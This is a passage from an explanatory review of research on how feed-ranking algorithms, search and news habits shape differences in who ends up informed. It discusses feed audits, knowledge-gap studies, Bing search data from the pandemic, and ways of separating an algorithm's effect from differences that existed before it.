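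The chronological feed shows some of these candidates. Epstein and colleagues used it as a list of posts from followed accounts and checked which of them also appeared in the ranked feed. But X can also draw on posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, and neither feed shows which of those X rejected. A recording may also stop before a low-ranked post appears.

In *Fairness in Online Social Network Timelines*, Hargreaves, Agosti and colleagues (2018) created six Facebook accounts before the 2018 Italian election. The accounts had no friends and followed the same 30 political pages. Five of them each "liked" pages of one political orientation, and the sixth liked none. The researchers recorded each account's feed up to 13 times a day and used Facebook's data service to obtain every post that the 30 pages had published.

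The researchers could therefore count what each account missed. The number of times a page appeared was not proportional to how much it posted, even for the account that liked nothing. For the account with centre-left likes, pages it had liked took more than 70 percent of the top positions. Six accounts without friends are very different from ordinary users, but the design lets researchers see which posts were available to show, for a small part of Facebook. The researchers also recorded when each post was published and when it appeared, which a study of timeliness would need.

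Researchers outside the platform can also rearrange a feed. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* describes a ten-day experiment in which software moved certain political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people. Researchers don't need the platform's permission to use this method, so they could use it to test a different order for job or health information. However, it can only rearrange posts that X has already selected.

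### When users in a test influence each other

People on a social network affect what their friends see. This violates the usual assumption in experiments that the group that gets a change doesn't affect the group that doesn't, or vice versa. For example, someone with a chronological feed may still miss news because ranked feeds hid it from friends who would have shared it.

Suppose a user has ten friends who might repost a vacancy. Each friend has a 20 percent chance of reposting it if they have a chronological feed, but only a 10 percent chance if they have a ranked feed, because they are less likely to see it. The user sees every repost in a chronological feed and half of them in a ranked one. The table shows the chance that the user sees reposts from enough friends.

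| User's feed | Friends' feeds | At least one friend | At least two friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked | Ranked | 40% | 9% |
| Chronological | Ranked | 65% | 26% |
| Chronological | Chronological | 89% | 62% |

An experiment that changes the feeds of a few scattered users compares the first two rows, but changing the whole platform would move everyone from the first row to the last. If hearing from one friend is enough, the experiment measures 25 of the full 49 percentage points, or about half. If a person needs to hear from two friends, it measures about 18 of 54 points, or a third. In this example, a standard feed experiment underestimates the effect of ranking, and the underestimate is larger when people need several sources.

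The difference between the groups can also overstate the benefit to job seekers as a whole. If LinkedIn's new suggestions help some users find jobs sooner, those users may take jobs that would otherwise have gone to users with the old suggestions. An accepted suggestion may also connect people in different halves of the test, in which case both halves gain a tie.

Researchers can reduce these problems by assigning whole communities to one version. This works best where people have few contacts outside their community. On X, where users all over the world follow the same accounts, such communities would be hard to find.

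### What a chronological feed favours

Hargreaves and colleagues give a simple formula for how much a chronological feed favours accounts that post often. If a page publishes Λ_j posts a day, all the pages a user follows publish Λ posts together, and the user reads the newest *K* posts, then the average number from that page is

*N*_j = *K* × Λ_j / Λ.

If a reader follows a news outlet that posts 45 times a day and five local employers that each post once a day, the ten newest posts will include, on average, nine from the outlet and one from the employers combined. Another of their formulas, 1 − (1 − 0.02)^10, gives each employer an 18 percent chance of appearing among those ten.

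A newest-first feed also benefits readers who visit often. If the accounts someone follows publish 50 posts a day, the ten newest cover a little less than five hours. Someone who reads ten posts once a day sees a fifth of what was published, while someone who does so five times a day at regular intervals can see nearly everything. A ranked feed could help the occasional visitor by keeping an important post near the top until they return, but whether it does depends on how it ranks posts.

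This affects how to read the 58 percent fall in news outlets' share on X. Many news organizations post dozens of times a day, so they probably take up a lot of space in a chronological feed. The fall would probably be smaller compared with a feed that gave every followed account equal space. The ranked feed also differs from the chronological one in two ways, since it reorders posts from followed accounts and adds posts from other accounts. Testing a feed that only reorders followed accounts' posts would show how much each change contributes.

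### How ranking changes what people post

All these experiments give readers different selections from the same supply of posts. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that they miss an important effect of ranking on the supply itself. People who post learn which messages ranking rewards with attention and produce more of them. Over time, this changes the information available to everyone, including people with chronological feeds.

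Chan and colleagues cite a 2022 study that gives some support for the mechanism. It found that people whose posts went viral then posted more often, and that their new posts resembled the successful one. This shows that people respond to attention, but not that posts become less accurate overall. If useful posts attract the most attention, the same process could improve what people post.

Feed ranking can affect access by changing what posters publish, which matters for groups that depend on particular sources. If a clinic's posts in a minority language attract few reactions, the clinic may stop writing them. Readers of that language then lose the information whichever feed they use, so an experiment that compares two feeds finds no difference. To detect the effect, researchers could vary how much attention posters receive and record what they publish afterwards. They could also compare what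 posters publish before and after a platform changes its ranking.

Clementson uses the argument to explain how mixed results on persuasion can coexist with serious risks. That is reasonable, but finding no effect in a short experiment is not evidence of a slower one, and a change in supply has to be measured separately.

### Researchers' access to platform data

Several of these obstacles would be smaller if researchers could use the platforms' own records. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives them two ways to do so for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

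Under the EU's Digital Services Act, qualifying researchers can ask for data that is already public, such as posts and the number of reactions they received. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaching the Act, including by obstructing this kind of access.

Since October 29, 2025, researchers have also been able to apply for platform data that is not public. They apply through a national regulator, which vets them and decides whether to require the platform to provide the data. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include effects on non-discrimination and freedom of information, so a study of access gaps could qualify. Under the Commission's rules, researchers can request data such as records of what people were shown, the data behind personalized recommendations and the results of platforms' own experiments.

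The experiments and audits described here collected their data before this route became available. Exposure histories could show when people in different groups saw the same piece of news, which none of the feed experiments reported. Finding out which posts the ranking left out would also require a record of those posts, and a platform may not keep one for long.

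## Surveys and search records of who ends up informed

A health warning that never appears in someone's feed may still reach them through television, a website or a friend, so what people know depends on all of these sources together. Researchers study this knowledge with surveys, quizzes and search records, and they found large knowledge gaps long before social media existed.

### The knowledge gap hypothesis

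In *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*, Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) proposed that when the media cover a subject more, people of higher social status learn about it faster than people of lower status, so the gap in knowledge tends to grow even if everyone learns something. They measured status by education and applied the hypothesis mainly to science and public affairs, not to subjects with a special audience, such as sport or share prices.

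They gave five reasons. Better-educated people tend to read more easily, know more about the subject already, have more contacts who discuss it, and choose to follow it more often. The fifth reason was that newspapers, which carried most science and political news at the time, wrote it for educated readers and often dropped a subject once it was no longer new.

Opinion polls provided the most striking evidence. In 1949, fewer than 20 percent of college-educated Americans believed that people would reach the moon in the foreseeable future. By 1965, more than 80 percent did, compared with 38 percent of people with a grade-school education. But the polls measured belief about the future, not knowledge of a fact, and the college-educated group had a larger share of young people in 1965 than in 1949.

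If publicity widens the gap, removing publicity should narrow it. A 1959 study tested people on current events in a town whose newspapers had been on strike for a week and in a nearby town whose paper was still publishing. On an 11-point scale, college-educated people scored 0.44 points higher than high-school graduates in the strike town and 1.08 points higher in the other town. However, the other town was smaller and generally better off, and nobody had tested either town before the strike.

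Tichenor and colleagues also asked 600 people in Minneapolis and St. Paul to read two science articles each and recall the content. Education correlated more strongly with understanding when newspapers had already covered the topic heavily. The difference appeared in all four comparisons, but none was large enough on its own to rule out chance.

### Later tests

*What we do and don't know* (Lind and Boomgaarden, 2019) combined the results of studies published between 1966 and 2018. It found that better-educated people knew more across countries and subjects, as long as the subject was not politically contested. Print and especially online media appeared to widen this gap, while television maintained it.

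Individual studies vary more. *Factors influencing COVID-19 knowledge-gap*, a survey in China, found that internet use widened the knowledge gap between education groups. Another Chinese survey, *Factors Influencing the Knowledge Gap regarding Influenza and Influenza Vaccination*, found that internet use narrowed the gap. Both surveyed people only once, so they compared people who used the internet more with people who used it less and did not track changes in anyone's knowledge.

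The result can also depend on which gap researchers measure. *Learning about climate politics during COP 21* describes what people learned during heavy coverage of the 2015 climate summit in Paris. Better-educated people learned more, as the hypothesis predicts, but people who knew little at the start partly caught up with those who knew a lot. A possible reason is that the most widely used media offered mainly basic information, which well-informed people already had.

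A knowledge gap can arise because less educated people see less news or because they learn less from the news they see. To separate these explanations, Wirz, de León and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Knowledge Gaps*, recorded the desktop browsing of 874 people in Germany and Switzerland from March to May 2020, then asked them about COVID-19. Better-educated people visited more news pages and read more articles about the virus. They were also more likely to know that the virus was thought to have come from animals, but no more likely to answer correctly about how dangerous it was.

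Less educated people seemed to learn at least as much as more educated people from each article about the virus's origin. Wirz and colleagues conclude that knowledge gaps come mainly from how much news people use. The evidence that less educated people learn just as well is thin, because only 18 people in the least educated group had read anything about the origin. People who read many articles may also have gained little from each one because they already knew the answer.

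The recordings also left out phone browsing. According to the influenza study, less educated people in China do a larger share of their browsing on phones. If the same is true in Germany and Switzerland, the recordings missed a larger share of less educated people's news than of other people's.

### Searches during the pandemic

*Disparate impacts on online information access during the Covid-19 pandemic* (Suh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2022) analysed 55 billion searches that Americans made on Microsoft's Bing in 2019 and 2020. The searches came from 25,150 ZIP codes, where 97 percent of the population lives. The researchers, some of whom worked at Microsoft, did not know who made each search, so they compared areas instead of individuals.

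To study income, for example, they divided the ZIP codes at a median household income of $55,224. They matched each poorer area with a richer one that was similar in race, education, unemployment, health insurance, population density and internet access. They then calculated how much the share of searches on a subject rose from the weeks before the pandemic, allowing for the usual seasonal changes. The table shows the difference in this increase, in percentage points, between one kind of area and otherwise similar areas.

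| Subject | Period in 2020 | Areas with | Difference in the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health conditions | First four weeks | Lower incomes | More than 200 points smaller |
| Health conditions | First four weeks | Fewer college graduates | More than 70 points larger |
| Unemployment | First month | More Black residents | 1,661 points larger |
| Visits to state unemployment sites | August | More Hispanic residents | 716 points larger |
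| Visits to state unemployment sites | August | Fewer college graduates | 517 points smaller |
| Stimulus payments and other financial help | Mid-April to mid-May | More Black residents | 5,119 points smaller |
| Help with buying food | Start of the pandemic | Fewer college graduates | 301 points larger |

The numbers are large because few people searched for these subjects before the pandemic. To illustrate the first row, Suh and colleagues describe an area whose residents made 1,000 searches a month about health conditions before the pandemic and about 10,000 during it. Residents of a similar but poorer area would have made about 8,000 during the pandemic. The researchers also counted visits to free learning sites such as Khan Academy. Where visits from one area rose from 100 a month to 500, visits from a similar area with lower incomes or more Hispanic residents rose to only 300.

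Some of the income gap could come from measuring the increases as percentages. Poorer areas searched for health conditions slightly more often before the pandemic, and the same rise is a smaller percentage of a higher starting point. In an invented example, the share of searches rises by two percentage points in both areas, from 0.20 to 2.20 percent in the richer area and from 0.25 to 2.25 percent in the poorer one. The increases are 1,000 and 800 percent, a difference about as large as the one the researchers found.

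Language may explain some of the other differences, because the researchers identified search terms only in English. A search in Spanish for the symptoms of the virus would not have counted. But language can't explain the gap in visits to learning sites, which the researchers counted by the site people clicked on, regardless of the search language.

Search records are better evidence of what people wanted to know than of what they learned. Areas with more Black residents searched more about unemployment, probably in part because more people there had lost work, so the extra searches aren't evidence of better access to information. Fewer searches about health could mean that people were less informed, or that a doctor or relative had already answered their questions. The data also omit the order in which Bing listed its results, so they don't show whether its ranking helped some areas more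 than others.

### A tornado in rural Mississippi

People without an internet connection leave no search records. In a disaster, they may also miss warnings that others receive online. On the night of March 24, 2023, a tornado killed 17 people in and around Rolling Fork, a small town in Mississippi. About 30 percent of the town's residents lived in rented mobile homes, and more than 20 percent were poor. The nearest city with a broadcast television news station was Jackson, 85 miles away.

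*Study explores social media's role in tornado disaster communication* (Gayman, 2026) describes research on a tornado by Cory Armstrong of the University of Nebraska–Lincoln and Matthew Van Dyke of the University of Alabama. They collected posts on X from two weeks before the tornado until July 8, and interviewed weather forecasters and emergency managers. People shared weather information mostly before the storm and in the 48 hours after it, while posts about news coverage were most common later. Armstrong thinks the news coverage probably came late because of the distance from Jackson.

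Most of the officials were concerned about barriers to informing rural areas, including limited broadband, little local news coverage and an audience divided among many media. Armstrong adds that some people can't follow the standard advice even if they receive it. Mobile home residents who have no way to leave need to know what else they can do, ideally before a storm approaches.

The study helps identify where communication can fail, but it doesn't measure an access gap. Posts on X show what people shared, but not which residents saw a warning or how many minutes they had to act on it. The interviews were with officials, not residents who might have missed the warnings. A survey asking residents when and how they first heard would provide this missing information, and could compare homes with and without broadband.

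### Where people get their news

Social media is now a main source of news in much of the world. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports the results of the Reuters Institute's 2026 Digital News Report, a survey in 48 markets. The sample was almost 100,000 people, according to the University of Oxford. On average, 54 percent of people used social media and video networks for news, 52 percent used television and 51 percent used news organizations' own websites and apps.

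Many people no longer look for news themselves. Eddy, Lipka and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,560 American adults in December 2025 for *Americans' Complicated Relationship With News*. Half said they mostly got news because they were looking for it, and 49 percent said they mostly came across it. Among people under 30, 73 percent mostly came across it, while 73 percent of those aged 65 and over mostly looked for it. Ranking algorithms are therefore likely to affect young people's news more than older people's, because young people have fewer habits through which they would find the same news another way.

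AI assistants are still a minor source of news. The 2026 Digital News Report found that weekly use of chatbots for news had risen from 7 to 10 percent worldwide in a year. According to Press Gazette, it was 16 percent among people under 35 and 7 percent among everyone else, but it had stayed at 6 percent in the United States and 4 percent in the United Kingdom. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that in August 2025, 9 percent of American adults said they got news from chatbots at least sometimes and 75 percent said they never did. Pew's figure is somewhat higher, but it includes people who sometimes use chatbots for news and may not do so every week.

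News outlets' audiences differ greatly in education. According to Pew Research Center, college graduates make up 62 percent of *The Atlantic*'s regular readers, but only 15 percent of Univision's regular audience and 16 percent of Telemundo's. Univision and Telemundo broadcast in Spanish, so the comparison reflects language as well as education.

These surveys cover where people get news rather than what they know. They also rely on memory, and people tend to report more news use than they have. *News Won't Find Me?* (Merten, Metoui and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that people interested in politics particularly overestimate their news activity on Facebook. A survey can therefore make the gap between interested and uninterested people look larger than it is.

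### Differences that come before the algorithm

To show that an algorithm amplified a gap between groups, researchers must compare what people received with what they would have received otherwise. The gap alone is not enough, because people differ in their interests, languages, devices and friends before an algorithm ranks anything.

Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, measured differences in the political content available to users before Facebook's ranking. They asked 1,115 American users for the public pages and groups they followed, and collected 193 million posts published by a sample of those pages and groups from 2012 to 2023. Political posts made up about 12 percent of what was available to users aged 18 to 24 and 25 percent for those aged 65 and over. The figures were about 14 percent for Hispanic users and 20 percent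 for White and Asian users.

The same differences also train the algorithm. Merten and colleagues describe how this happens on social media:

- Users follow accounts, which then supply posts for their feeds.
- The platform uses their past clicks and shares to infer whether they are interested in news.
- It gives priority to posts that their friends have reacted to, and friends tend to have similar incomes and interests.
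- It recommends what similar users liked, so a fan of a television show may see less news if other fans rarely click on it.

Merten and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which people with more education, income and interest in politics were more likely to be on a platform's list of users interested in news or politics. People on the list also reported seeing more news and political content. An algorithm can therefore treat groups differently without data on anyone's education, and it may be showing people what they want to see.

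The next table starts with the shares that Zaman and colleagues found for the oldest and youngest users, then adds two invented feeds.

| | Aged 65 and over | Aged 18 to 24 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political posts from followed pages and groups | 25% | 12% | 13 points |
| Feed that ranks all political posts lower | 15% | 8% | 7 points |
| Feed that relies on past clicks | 30% | 8% | 22 points |

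A survey would show that older users saw more politics than younger users in either feed. The gap was 6 points narrower in the first feed than in the posts available, and 9 points wider in the second, where it reached 22 points. Someone who saw only the second feed might attribute the whole gap to the algorithm.

The pages people follow are not a perfect baseline either, because earlier recommendations may have led users to them. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, X's ranked feed changed which accounts people followed. Posts from followed sources also made up only 30 to 40 percent of what Facebook users saw in 2021 and 2022.

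### Before and after a ranking change

Researchers can separate an algorithm's effect from earlier differences between people by observing the same people before and after the ranking changes. Their education and language stay the same, so these can't explain a sudden change in the gap. Other events can explain it, so researchers also need a comparison group that the ranking change did not affect.

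Zaman and colleagues examined three changes to Facebook's ranking. After the January 2018 change, which favoured posts that start conversations, the share of political posts was 15.5 percent higher than expected in the first year and 22.1 percent higher over four years. The number of political posts hardly changed, and the researchers conclude that Facebook had filtered out non-political posts.

Their data cover what pages and groups published, not what appeared in feeds, so they don't show this directly. Pages may instead have published fewer non-political posts once these attracted less attention. Ranking would still be the cause, but by changing what was published. The estimate also depends on a forecast of what would have happened without the change, and the four years after it included a presidential election, the pandemic and another ranking change. The main results are averages, so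 they don't show whether the change widened any gap between groups of people.

In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) compared reactions to 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organizations with reactions to about 400,000 posts by 21 other pages, such as shops and sports leagues. Between 2021 and 2024, when Meta was giving news a lower priority, average reactions to news posts fell by 78 percent. Reactions to the other pages rose by the same percentage, and the news organizations did not post less. Reactions to news began to recover around the time Meta reversed the policy in January 2025.

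This is strong evidence that ranking reduced the visibility of news, although it uses reactions as a proxy for views. Low-quality outlets lost the most, so the remaining news may have been more accurate on average. The data cover outlets rather than readers, so they don't show who became less informed.

The same cut can affect two readers very differently. Suppose both see ten news stories a week on Facebook, and one also reads 20 on news websites. If the number on Facebook falls by 78 percent, the reader who only uses Facebook is left with about two stories and the other with about 22. The difference is still 20 stories, but the ratio has gone from 3:1 to about 10:1, even though the algorithm made the same cut for both. British research cited by Merten and colleagues found that people of lower status were less likely to visit news websites but about as likely as others to find news on social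 media, which suggests that the readers with no other source would more often be poorer or less educated.

### Linking surveys to recorded feeds

The other way is to record what appears in people's feeds and link it to their survey answers. Merten and colleagues did this with 413 people from a Dutch panel. Those more interested in politics had more news in their Facebook feeds and read more news that they found on social media. People were also less likely to continue to other news after reading a story they had found on social media than after reading one on a news website.

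The study measures actual exposure, which surveys alone can't do, but it doesn't isolate the effect of Facebook's ranking. A politically interested person may see more news because they follow newspapers, because their friends share articles, or because Facebook shows them more news based on their past clicks. Separating these causes would also require a record of the posts that Facebook left out.

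Some evidence also suggests that social media narrows gaps. Mangold and colleagues (2021), in *The overstated generational gap in online news use*, analysed the browsing histories of 2,970 German internet users in 2012 and 2,045 in 2018. Generations differed less in their news use than researchers had commonly assumed, and social media use was associated with less avoidance of news. This result does not contradict the Dutch one, because a platform can increase everyone's access to news while its ranking gives more of it to people who are already interested.

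A study that combined the two methods could measure how a ranking change affects knowledge. Suppose college graduates answer 70 percent of questions about the news correctly before the change, and other people answer 50 percent correctly. Afterwards, graduates score 72 percent and others 46 percent among users whose feeds changed, compared with 71 and 50 percent among users whose feeds did not. The gap has grown by 6 points among the first set of users and 1 point among the second, so the ranking change widened it by 5 points. Researchers could then check the recorded feeds to see whether the two education groups had lost different amounts of news.

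Guess and colleagues' randomized feed experiments in 2020 came close to this design, but their headline results are averages for all users.

Finding the right participants may be harder than designing the study. Only 3 percent of people in the Swiss part of Wirz and colleagues' sample had a low level of education, compared with 14 percent in the population. People without broadband, like some of those Mississippi officials worried about, would have no feed to record.
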